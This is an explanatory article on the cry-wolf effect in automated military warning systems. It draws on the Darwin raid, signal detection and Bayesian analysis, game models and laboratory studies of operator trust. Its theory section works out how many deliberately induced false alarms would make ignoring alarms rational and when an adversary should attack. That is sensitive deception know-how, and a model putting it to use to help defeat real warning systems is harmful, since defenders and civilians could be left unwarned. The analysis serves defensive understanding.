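# Deliberately caused false alarms and operator trust in automated military warning

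## Background: false alarms, trust and the cry-wolf effect

Armed forces rely on automated systems to warn them of attack, from radars that track aircraft to software that monitors military networks for intruders. All of these systems sometimes raise false alarms, meaning alarms when no attack is under way. Operators who have experienced many false alarms may respond late to the next alarm or ignore it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy. The effect gives an adversary a reason to cause false alarms deliberately, because if the defenders no longer trust their warning system when a real attack comes, the attacker achieves surprise even though the system worked.

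On 19 February 1942, a warning was disbelieved before Japanese aircraft bombed Darwin, a port in northern Australia. At 9.35 that morning the town's radio station received a message that a large number of aircraft had passed over Bathurst Island, to the north, heading south. The station passed the message to the air force operations room two minutes later, but nobody sounded the general alarm until just before ten, probably seconds before the first bomb fell. About 250 people died. These times come from *Commission of Inquiry Concerning the Circumstances Connected with the Attack* (Lowe, 1945). Lowe, a judge, heard about a hundred witnesses within five weeks of the raid. He thought a prompt alarm might well have saved some of the men working on ships at the pier, and that even fifteen minutes' warning might have let ships get under way.

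Earlier alarms may be part of the reason for the delay. On 8 February Darwin had sounded an alert for two flights of twenty Japanese planes each. Fighters took off to meet them but no raiders came, according to a newspaper report two days later, *20 Enemy Planes Pass Timor*. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare says that a series of false alarms had made the town less alert and led the air force to tighten its already strict rules for identifying aircraft before giving a warning. The article gives no specific source for this, and Lowe heard a different excuse. Some American P-40 fighters had turned back to Darwin in bad weather that morning, and the operations staff supposedly spent the time discussing whether these were the reported aircraft. Lowe found this hard to accept, since most of the P-40s had already landed and the reported aircraft were coming from the wrong direction.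 Hartley (1988), in *The Japanese Attack on Darwin*, a study by an Australian colonel at the US Army War College, blamed a failure to accept that an air attack was likely. The alarm at Darwin was clearly disbelieved, but the cry-wolf effect is only a possible reason.

### The warning chain

In an automated warning system, a sensor, such as a radar or an infrared satellite, collects signals. A detector, nowadays a piece of software, turns the signals into a measure of how strongly they point to an attack. When that measure passes a set threshold, the system raises an alarm. An operator compares the alarm with any other available information and reports to a commander, who decides whether to sound the sirens, launch fighters or open fire.

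Darwin's warning chain had people in place of machines. A locally built radar set near the town did not yet work because it lacked its antenna, according to a March 2015 article on HistoryNet. A missionary with a radio served as the sensor, and officers in the operations room served as the detector, having to decide what the aircraft were. The same article suggests that a working radar might only have confirmed the air force's belief that the P-40s were returning. That seems right, since more sensing does little good when the doubt is about whose aircraft they are. The missionary's message did not settle that question either. He later confirmed that he had specified only a "large number" of aircraft, according to the military historian Lewis in *Curious Career of John Gribble*.

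Setting an alarm threshold means deciding whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse, since a lower threshold catches more real attacks but produces more false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that system designers usually make this choice. People further along the warning chain can in effect change it. An operator who wants a second source before waking the commander adds his own threshold to the software's, and an organisation can do the same by rule. If the account in Weapons and Warfare is correct, the air force did this at Darwin by withholding warnings until it had identified incoming aircraft beyond dispute, and the services relaxed the procedure after the raid because they now preferred false alarms to another surprise. On this account, the cry-wolf effect operated through the procedure, so an officer could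 have delayed the alarm without disbelieving the report himself.

Machine learning mainly changes the detector. In older systems, engineers write the rules, for example that an object above a certain speed, on a certain heading and without a friendly identification code counts as a threat. With a learned detector, developers instead adjust many internal parameters until its scores separate recorded attacks from recorded harmless events, so it can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down. But real attacks are rare, so developers have to train it on a handful of them or on exercises and simulations, and its scores may be unreliable for events unlike the training data. Operators usually cannot trace an alarm to a reason, as they could with a written rule, which makes each alarm harder to check. An adversary can also search for inputs that push the score over the alarm threshold.

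Retraining can build operators' distrust into the detector itself. If operators have dismissed a long run of alarms of one type and developers update the detector with those verdicts, it will give that type a lower score. If the score falls below the alarm threshold, even a new operator who never saw the false alarms will not be shown the next alarm of that type.

### Four outcomes, and the one number operators notice

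Signal detection theory, the standard way of describing detectors, sorts every monitored event into one of four outcomes.

| | Attack under way | No attack under way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System raises an alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

Engineers tend to judge a detector by the share of real attacks it catches and the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. An operator learns from experience how often an alarm turns out to be true, which is called the positive predictive value. If she has answered fifty alarms and one was real, the value is two per cent, regardless of the manufacturer's test results.

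The share of a detector's alarms that are false can change greatly even when its error rates stay the same, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored events that are real attacks. If an army moves a detector from a busy front to a quiet border, it still catches the same share of attacks and flags the same share of harmless events, but there are hardly any attacks to catch, so nearly all of its alarms are false. This follows from Bayes' theorem and does not mean the detector is faulty.

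The cry-wolf effect can be reasonable. An operator who slows down after forty-nine false alarms has correctly learned from experience that most alarms are false. But the fiftieth alarm looks like the others, and one missed air raid does far more harm than forty-nine wasted trips to the shelter. Whether she should respond depends on that difference in harm as well as on the probability that the alarm is real, and day-to-day experience mostly teaches her about the probability.

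### Trust and what operators do

Operators depend on a warning system through compliance, which means acting on its alarms, and reliance, which means taking its silence as an all-clear without checking for themselves. False alarms give an operator reason to comply less, while misses give her reason to rely less, so she keeps looking at the raw radar picture during quiet periods and neglects her other work. Earlier theory had implied that compliance and reliance were independent, but Dixon and colleagues found in an experiment that false alarms reduced both.

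Trust is an attitude, a belief about how good the system is, while compliance and reliance are behaviour. They usually move together, but at Darwin they did not. Wing Commander Griffith, who commanded the air station, told Lowe that he had not taken the planes over Bathurst Island for returning Americans, yet he raised no alarm. Hartley presumes that Griffith thought the decision belonged to the area headquarters, which also had the message. Conversely, a crew ordered to treat every alarm as real would comply even with a system it held in contempt. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer a crew's trust from how quickly it responds to alarms, or its behaviour from a questionnaire about trust.

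Operators can trust a warning system too little or too much. A distrustful operator may ignore a true alarm. A complacent operator does not check the system enough because it has usually been right. Such an operator may overlook a threat because the system shows no alarm, or may act on a false alarm without looking at the evidence. If the operator controls missiles, acting on a false alarm can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft.

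Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms and may restore compliance, but the system then misses more attacks, while operators have less and less reason to check for themselves. Telling crews to trust their equipment has a similar drawback. The sensible aim is trust that matches how well the system performs in current conditions. One way to pursue this is calibrated confidence, in which the system gives each alarm a probability that matches how often such alarms are real. For example, about three in ten alarms marked "30 per cent" should be real.

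### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms are errors in which the system classifies something harmless as an attack. In 1983, for example, Soviet early-warning equipment registered sunlight on high clouds as American missiles. Better sensors and software, or a second source of data, can reduce these errors.

Other false alarms are by-products of something the adversary is doing for its own reasons, such as a patrol, an exercise or a raid on somebody else. The Darwin alert of 8 February may belong here. It was based on advice that Japanese planes had passed over Timor, and they may have been heading elsewhere. The Minister for Air, Arthur Drakeford, declined to say whether they had come near Darwin, but he insisted, in *20 Enemy Planes Pass Timor*, that the absence of an attack did not make this alert or earlier ones false alarms. This is a fair defence of the observers, who may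 have reported exactly what they saw. But for the people of Darwin the alert still ended after two hours without an attack, and that experience shapes their response to the next siren. The alert counts as false in the sense used here because no attack on Darwin was under way.

An adversary can also cause false alarms deliberately, for example by flying aircraft at a border and turning them back at the last moment, or by feeding a sensor a signal built to resemble an attack. The purpose of these induced false alarms may be to discredit the warning system, to watch how the defence reacts or to tire out its crews, and the system can lose credibility whichever it is. In a related tactic called conditioning, the adversary repeats a harmless event, such as a large exercise near the frontier every spring, until the other side stops treating it as a sign of attack. Conditioning can work without setting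 off any alarms, because it acts on what analysts and commanders expect.

The three origins are distinct in principle, but by-products and induced alarms can look identical to the defender because the difference lies in the adversary's intentions, which do not appear in alarm logs. An exercise may be both real training and a way to dull the neighbours' attention. Often only the attacker's own files could show what was intended.

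The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz thought it hardly matters to the defender whether a false alarm is deliberate. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) called false alarms offensive weapons and argued that even unintended ones disarm the defence against later dangers. The book distinguishes naive dangers, roughly those without intent, such as a storm, from cynical ones, such as an opponent who can exploit the state of the defence. He argued that a few false alarms are enough to increase the power of surprise for both kinds. He attributed this power entirely to the people who receive the warnings, since false alarms would do no harm if nobody took note of them.

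The thesis is persuasive about the moment when the next alarm sounds. An operator who cannot tell why the last ten alarms were false will discount the eleventh by the same amount whatever their cause. The thesis is less convincing about the periods before and after. A defender who discovers that the enemy staged the false alarms has reason to become more watchful, while one who learns that they came from a faulty part, since replaced, has reason to trust the system again. Breznitz himself gave a chapter to attempts to restore credibility by explaining the false alarms. Origin also affects the timing of the danger, because an adversary, unlike a storm, can wait until people have stopped heeding the warnings. If the defenders fix one cause of false alarms, the adversary can look for another. His point about the receiving mind also needs a small amendment, because developers can now retrain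 detectors on the verdicts of tired operators, which could carry the operators' distrust into the detector.

### The evidence and its limits

How many false alarms it takes to produce the cry-wolf effect, and whether an adversary can produce it on demand, are empirical questions. Researchers can use probability theory to work out how a rational operator should treat an alarm, but real operators may behave differently. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the number of false alarms and hold everything else fixed, but the conditions are less realistic. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, tested 32 students in sessions with under an hour of trials, and a real failure occurred on half of those trials. A crew on air-defence watch may go a whole career without a real attack. Experiments in which researchers attack AI systems establish what an adversary can make a detector report, but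 showing that its operators then stop believing it requires further evidence.

Historical cases involve the real stakes and adversaries that laboratory studies lack, but each war happened only once, and the sources disagree. For example, Hartley lists a separate warning to Darwin at 9.15 from a naval coastwatcher on Melville Island. Lewis calls that warning a myth because the man's radio could not reach the naval station that supposedly took the message, and he did not join the navy until three weeks after the raid. Historians who cannot agree on how many warnings there were are unlikely to agree on how much earlier false alarms influenced the officers who received those warnings. The cases people remember are also biased, because books record false alarms that came before a disaster but mostly omit those that came before a prompt and successful response.

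Investigators of single incidents can question the operators while memories are fresh, but they also hear excuses, as Lowe suspected he had. Operating records from systems in daily use cover far more alarms than any inquiry could, but many of those systems face no enemy trying to fool them. Direct evidence on AI warning systems in military service is scarcer still, because armed forces seldom publish how often their systems raise false alarms or what the operators did next.

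## Theory: why most alarms of rare attacks are false, and what an adversary gains

Real operators can be judged against an ideal one who knows exactly how good the warning system is and cares only about limiting the harm from mistakes. Probability theory shows how this ideal operator would treat alarms. She would sometimes be right to ignore them, and an adversary who causes enough false alarms can make ignoring them the right choice without tiring or confusing her.

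### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory grew out of work on electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then applied it to yes-or-no judgements of every kind. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives as examples whether a patient has cancer, whether luggage contains explosives and whether a plane intends to attack a ship. A detector scores the evidence for an attack. Attacks tend to score higher than harmless events, but scores vary within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. A score in the overlap could come from either group, so the detector will make some mistakes wherever the alarm threshold is set.

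The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Raising it requires a better sensor or better software. A change of settings is enough to move the threshold, but that reduces either misses or false alarms by increasing the other.

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless events. If the curves for harmless events and attacks are both normal with the same spread, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the first peak and 1.64 below the second. The distance between the peaks, d′, is therefore 3.97, which makes this a very good detector.

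The best place for the threshold depends on how rare attacks are and what each error costs. For any score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the attack curve divided by the height of the harmless curve. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard result in terms of payoffs. In terms of costs, the system should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

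((1 − p) / p) × (C_f / C_m)

Here p is the base rate, C_f is how much worse it is to answer a false alarm than to ignore it, and C_m is how much worse it is to ignore a true alarm than to answer it. The threshold should be stricter when attacks are rarer and more lenient when the consequences of a miss are worse.

If ignoring a true alarm is 15 times as bad as answering a false one, the ratio in the example should be 999/15, or about 67. The system's actual threshold puts it at only 3.9, which is far too lenient. The best setting would catch 82% of attacks and flag about 0.12% of harmless events. The existing threshold would be right if a miss were about 258 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who expects blame for a missed attack may well weigh the two errors that way, but the crew who have to respond to every alarm may not.

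### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Bayes' rule turns the detector's error rates into the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. With H for the share of attacks the system catches and F for the share of harmless events it flags,

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

On average, the system in the example catches 9.5 of the 10 attacks and flags 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless events, so 9.5 of its 109.4 alarms, or 8.7%, are true. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 8.7%, but about eleven in twelve alarms are false.

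Catching more attacks would barely raise the PPV. Even a system that missed nothing would have a PPV of only 9.1%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 16%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software catches every intrusion and flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are. Catching only 70% of intrusions has a much smaller effect, lowering the 66% to 58%.

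Axelsson thought security officers would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He admitted that nobody had tested this in computer security. He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and concluded from them that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If he was right, the crew in the worked example would have stopped trusting the alarms before any adversary acted.

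His site was hypothetical, but Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, one alert in 10,000 is real, so answering every alert is worthwhile only if ignoring a real attack does at least about ten thousand times as much harm as answering a false alert.

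The system's silence is much more trustworthy than its alarms. In the example, it stays silent on about 9,890 events, of which an average of 0.5 are attacks, or roughly one in 20,000. Extra false alarms do not change this rate. A perfectly informed operator would therefore comply less with alarms after many false ones but rely on silence as much as before, unlike the students whom Dixon and colleagues tested.

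### When ignoring alarms is rational

An operator hears an alarm that is true with probability v. If she answers, she wastes C_f with probability 1 − v. If she ignores it, she loses C_m with probability v. Answering is cheaper on average when vC_m is greater than (1 − v)C_f, which rearranges to

v > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Botzer and colleagues derive the same rule from payoffs. They point out that the operator needs the PPV to apply it, but information about a warning system usually includes only its hit and false alarm rates.

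If C_m is 15 times C_f, the cutoff is 1/16, or 6.25%. In the example, 8.7% of alarms are real, which is above the cutoff, so the operator should answer. If she answers every alarm, she wastes 99.9 responses, but if she ignores them all, she misses 9.5 attacks, which is as bad as wasting 142.5 responses.

Suppose an adversary now adds 100 induced false alarms. There are still 9.5 true alarms, but the total rises to 209.4, so the PPV falls to 4.5%. Answering every alarm would mean 199.9 wasted responses, while ignoring every alarm is still as bad as 142.5 wasted responses, so the operator should stop answering. An extra 43 induced alarms would have been enough to bring this about. The detector catches attacks as well as before, but every attack it catches will go unanswered. The operator's distrust is not an error of judgement, and training her out of it would increase the expected loss. If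 she keeps answering anyway, the adversary has still doubled the defenders' wasted effort.

Under the rule, operators answer either every alarm or none, but real operators often answer roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. An adversary's false alarms would therefore weaken the response gradually, and the adversary could not count on a sudden collapse.

The defenders might raise the threshold, which works well against induced alarms that only just pass it, but poorly against good imitations, which score as high as real attacks. Suppose the adversary stages 150 perfect imitations alongside the 10 real attacks. Even if the higher threshold removed every ordinary false alarm, only one in sixteen of the remaining alarms would be real, which is exactly the cutoff. In general, an adversary with perfect imitations can defeat any threshold by staging more than C_m/C_f of them for each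 real attack. Faking fifteen radar signals may cost almost nothing, but flying towards a defended border fifteen times uses fuel and perhaps loses pilots.

The defenders can also lower the cutoff below which the crew stops answering alarms. If the crew can check an alarm in a way that is half as burdensome as their present response and protects them equally well, the cutoff falls to 3.2%, and they have reason to answer again at 4.5%. The effect would be larger if operators shared the designer's view that a miss is 258 times as bad as a false alarm. They would then keep answering until the adversary had added about 2,350 false alarms.

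### When the false alarms are themselves a warning

The calculation so far assumes 10 attacks, however many alarms the adversary induces. But a sudden doubling of alarms can be evidence that an attack is coming, because that is an obvious explanation if the operator suspects someone is causing them. Suppose the surge leads her to expect three times as many attacks.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Answer, with a cutoff of 6.25%? |
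| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interference | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% | Yes |
| 100 induced alarms | 9.5 | 199.9 | 4.5% | No |
| 100 induced alarms, attacks expected to triple | 28.5 | 199.7 | 12.5% | Yes |

The operator should answer alarms again once she expects about 14 attacks instead of 10, a rise of 40%, so the expected number doesn't need to triple. This is a serious problem for the adversary, because even mild suspicion can cancel the effect of a hundred induced alarms.

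An adversary can avoid this by causing alarms for long periods without attacking. A surge points to an attack only if surges are more common when attacks are coming than at other times. If the adversary causes the same number of alarms every week of the year, the operator can't use that number to tell which weeks will bring an attack. However, this takes a lot of effort. In the example, if every attack comes during a surge, surges must fill at least 71% of the time for the operator to still be right to ignore the alarms. If only half the attacks come during surges, 36% is enough. Throughout the surges, the defenders can study the false alarms and perhaps find the cause.

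An adversary can also hide that the false alarms are deliberate. He can increase their number too slowly for anyone to notice a surge, or make them look like the result of bad weather or a faulty part. His best option is to exploit false alarms that occur anyway. Axelsson repeats security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then used to false alarms. Such a burglar doesn't need to cause any beforehand, so he gives no advance warning.

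The adversary also chooses how often to attack, based on how the defenders respond. If he sees that they ignore alarms, he gains from attacking more often. Once attacks exceed about 14 per 10,000 events, the defenders should start answering alarms again. A policy of ignoring alarms is therefore unstable against someone who makes many small attacks and whose successes the defenders eventually discover, such as a network intruder. It is much more dangerous against an enemy who plans a single large attack, because the defenders will have no earlier missed attacks to learn from.

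### A game between those who warn and those who must respond

False alarms can also come from the defenders' own side, when the people who give warnings care more about safety, or less about disruption, than the people who must act on them. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model this as a game between an authority and an evacuee. A detector signals to the authority whether there is a threat, and is equally accurate whether or not one exists. The authority then either orders an evacuation or stays quiet. The evacuee knows only whether an order was given and must guess what the detector showed.

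An evacuee who leaves loses something, such as pay. Staying during a real threat does far more harm, and leaving prevents most but not all of it. The evacuee should leave if the probability of a threat, given the order, exceeds the loss from leaving divided by the harm that leaving is expected to prevent when the threat is real. This is the operator's rule in different notation.

If the authority minds an evacuation less than the evacuee does, it may want people out even when the detector shows nothing. Its orders are then weaker evidence of a threat. Rigos and colleagues identify the cry-wolf effect with an outcome in which the authority always orders an evacuation after a threat signal and sometimes after an all-clear, and the evacuee obeys only some of the time. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the detector is accurate enough, the authority no longer wants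 to evacuate people after an all-clear, so it gives the order only after a threat signal, and the evacuee always obeys.

Their numerical example has a flaw. They put the harm at $1.5 million, the cost of leaving at $200 for the evacuee and $100 for the authority, the cost of giving the order at $20 per person, and the prior probability of a threat at 5 in 10,000. An evacuee who leaves still has a 1% chance of coming to harm in a real threat. They report the cry-wolf outcome when the detector is right 80% of the time, and full obedience when it is right 90% of the time. But at these costs, the evacuee should leave whenever the probability of a threat exceeds about 1.3 in 10,000. She puts it at 5 in 10,000 before any order, and hearing an order cannot make a threat less likely, so she should also obey every time when the detector is right 80% of the time.

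The mechanism itself is sound, and it is easier to see when leaving costs more. If leaving costs the evacuee $1,500 and the detector is right 80% of the time, then in the model the authority orders an evacuation after about 28% of all-clears, and the evacuee obeys about 23% of orders. If the detector is right 90% of the time, she obeys every order.

Rigos and colleagues recommend better detectors and advise authorities to announce drills as drills, so that practice does not weaken real orders. They also find that making orders more expensive for the authority can restore obedience, because people know the authority would not incur the expense without good reason. In the repaired example, this happens once an order costs more than about $86 per person. They consider this wasteful compared with a better detector.

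A headquarters that fears a surprise attack and units that lose sleep over every alert could be in the same position as the authority and the evacuee. However, the game has no adversary, and both players know how accurate the detector is. An enemy who secretly caused false alarms would make the detector less accurate than headquarters and the units believed, and a unit that noticed first might ignore warnings that headquarters still trusted. The game also lasts only one round, so it leaves out the effect of earlier false alarms, which is the subject of the fable. The evacuee disobeys because she understands the authority's motives.

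### Saving a deception for high stakes

An adversary who has made the defenders distrust their alarms must still decide when to attack. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied this kind of choice for resources such as double agents, cracked codes and sudden changes in standard operating procedures. Using the resource may reveal it, so the owner must weigh a gain now against a possibly larger one later. In his model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes pass a certain level.

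He illustrates this with a dice game in which a player pays to stay in the game while waiting for a roll good enough to use the resource on. The best policy is to act on a three or higher, which is worth $8.25 on average. Acting on the first roll, whatever it shows, is worth $7, and holding out for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They define stealth, S, as the probability that a resource survives being used, and persistence, P, as the probability that it survives a period in which its owner leaves it alone. The value of the resource is then

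V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

where q is the probability that the stakes in a given period are high enough for the owner to act, G is his average gain when he does, and w discounts gains that come a period later. Low stealth, high persistence and rare events with very large stakes all favour waiting. If the stakes never change, he should use the resource at once.

Defenders' distrust of their alarms is a resource of this kind, and it probably has very low stealth, since one real attack would make defenders believe the next alarm. Suppose the distrust never survives an attack, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. If the distrust survives a year's wait with probability 0.9, the adversary should wait until the stakes reach 4. If that probability is only 0.2, the adversary should attack at once, even for a stake of 1. Stakes that double at each step,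 from 1 to 32, describe international crises better. With those stakes and a 0.9 probability that the distrust survives each year's wait, the adversary should wait for a 16 or a 32.

Defenders therefore cannot assume that alarms in a crisis are as likely to be false as alarms in quiet times. Most of an operator's experience comes from low-stakes occasions, which a patient adversary lets pass. An operator who has correctly measured the share of alarms that are real (the PPV) in an ordinary week may still be badly wrong about that share in a crisis. Axelrod similarly thinks that national leaders may be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

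The comparison may not hold for persistence, because a cracked code may stay useful without further effort, while distrust can fade when new crews arrive or engineers repair the detector. The adversary may therefore have to keep causing alarms to maintain it. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on the decision to use the resource. This assumption fits a spy who waits for an important battle better than an invader, who picks the date of the attack and so partly creates the stakes.

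### Learning and costs

The response rule assumes that the operator knows the PPV, but a real operator has to estimate it from the alarms she has seen. At a PPV of 8.7%, and if alarms are independent, about one operator in six will see only false alarms in her first twenty. With only her own experience, she would need 47 false alarms in a row before she could say with 95% confidence that the PPV was below the 6.25% cutoff. If a few false alarms are enough to destroy belief, as Breznitz held, people either stop believing alarms much sooner than this evidence justifies or start out doubtful.

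The operator also has to learn whether each alarm was true. A radar crew usually finds out within the hour whether bombers have arrived, but a network analyst who dismisses an alert may never discover that the intruder was real. The system will then seem less accurate to the analyst than it is.

The rule also treats every missed attack as equally harmful. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, criticise traditional signal detection research for ignoring how the value of outcomes varies. A missed attack might be one reconnaissance plane or the opening of a war. An operator who cares only about the average can use the average harm, but one who dreads the worst case will keep responding to alarms below the cutoff. Prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Lynn and colleagues discuss alongside signal detection, suggests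 the same when operators are told that the probability of an attack is small, because people tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight.

An operator can also choose a response between full and none. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes rules based on waiting. Waiting does little harm when an intruder needs days to find what he wants, but it may be disastrous when a missile is minutes away.

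The conclusion that the operator should ignore alarms after the adversary's intervention is the most sensitive to these assumptions. It depends on treating a missed attack as 15 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio used only for illustration. At a PPV of 4.5%, the operator should ignore alarms only if that ratio is below about 21.

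## Laboratory experiments: how operators respond to false alarms

People often depart from the ideal operator's rule of answering either every alarm or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students computer tasks and sounded alarms while they worked. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the other tasks affected responses modestly.

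Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. The loss would be far greater if attacks were rare. In the worked example, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 8.7%, an operator who matched would respond to fewer than one of the 9.5 attacks that the system caught. An adversary who added 100 false alarms would halve that number, but ordinary false alarms would already have caused most of the missed responses. Bliss did not test alarms that were so rarely true, and later results suggest that people answer somewhat more of them than strict matching predicts.

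False alarms also slow people's responses. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found that most responses were still quick when 39% of warnings were true. When 25% were true, the lowest share they tested, people clearly took longer to respond.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at individuals. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students in Berlin ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while a quality-control system raised alarms about faulty containers. The system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones in every group. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which gave each group a PPV of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Students practised on 100 containers, then saw the system's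 true error rates. They could not check whether an alarm was correct. A right decision earned two points, and either kind of mistake lost two.

By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and almost all when 70% or 90% were true. The share of alarms that were true (the PPV) accounted for about half of the variation in response rates (partial eta squared = 0.54). Few individuals matched their response rate to the PPV, although the group averages look like probability matching. Of the 35 students in the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all of them. Fewer than half of these students therefore fit Axelsson's estimate that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

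The students who ignored their alarms were using a good strategy for the game. Both kinds of mistake lost the same number of points, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them lost the fewest points and left more time for the sums. An air-defence commander would judge the same behaviour very differently.

Experience with an automated aid can push people further towards blindly following nearly all of its alarms or almost none. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang asked 41 students to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while an automated aid searched drone photographs for people. About 70% of its alarms were true. Students followed 29% of alarms without looking at the photographs in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25, but hardly anyone was near that later average. Sixteen students followed nearly every alarm without looking, and 15 almost never did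 so, though they could still follow an alarm after checking the photographs. An adversary who knew how often a system's alarms were false would therefore not know how the operator on duty would respond.

### Fighter pilots and missile warnings

In the experiment closest to military warning, US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a high-fidelity simulator, with a sensor that warned them of missiles. The researchers tested three false alarm rates and two levels of automation. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010) describes the experiment, which dates from the 1990s. Cafarelli submitted a master's thesis on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998. The Air Force office responsible for a common missile warning system paid for the study.

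As the false alarm rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less, reacted to its alerts more slowly and preferred the lower level of automation, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the benefits and drawbacks of using automation and to the difficulty and danger of the task.

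The missile hits are the most important result because they connect false alarms with lost aircraft, while most experiments measure only button presses. It is also worrying that false alarms led pilots to prefer the lower level of automation, which protected them less in the scenarios tested. An adversary who could trigger such a sensor at will might benefit both from slower reactions and from pilots turning the automation down.

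Each further rise in the false alarm rate slowed the pilots' reactions by less than the one before. If this holds more widely, an adversary gains most from causing the first false alarms in a previously reliable system, and much less from adding more to a system that already produces many. But pilots on a combat mission expect missiles and have good reason to keep responding. A peacetime crew watching for a surprise attack doesn't expect one, so its response might keep getting worse as false alarms increase.

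### Trust in alarms and trust in silence

Joachim Meyer, who researches how people use warning systems, introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in the early 2000s. In the strict version of his theory, false alarms do not affect reliance and misses do not affect compliance.

An adversary can most easily surprise operators who have stopped believing alarms but still trust the system when it is silent. If false alarms also make operators distrust that silence, they will watch the radar picture themselves and may spot the attack, though their other work will suffer.

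Dixon and colleagues tested the theory with four groups of eight students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a hard-to-read dial, and had to press a key whenever the reading left its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group had no automated aid, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures.

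| Aid | Average response time to a failure when the aid announced it | Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 seconds (no announcement) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts, but false alarms did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, and they detected failures less well than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay, probably because they checked the dial first.

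The theory's prediction about reliance failed. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid controlled the ball much worse than those with the perfect aid, even on trials when the aid stayed silent. The difference was about 1.9 standard deviations based on the reported statistics, but this estimate is rough because each group had only eight people. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have been watching the dial themselves when they could have left that to the aid.

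The students had good reason to watch it, however, because the aid raised an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues considered whether students anticipated the alarms in this way, but pointed out that this should have made their responses faster. They also suggested that the frequent sounds were distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they spoil people's opinion of the whole system. Anticipation and distraction, at least, would explain less on a military watch, where silence is normal.

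Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, got a different result with student pilots, who did a similar joystick task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. When the researchers lowered the alert threshold, raising the ratio of false alarms to misses from 1:1 to 4:1, the pilots complied less but their joystick control improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false alarm rate can be justified because misses have serious consequences. But they tested only a mild increase in false alarms. With the simple two-state alerts, the share of alerts that were true fell from 78% to 72%, compared with 56% for Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid.

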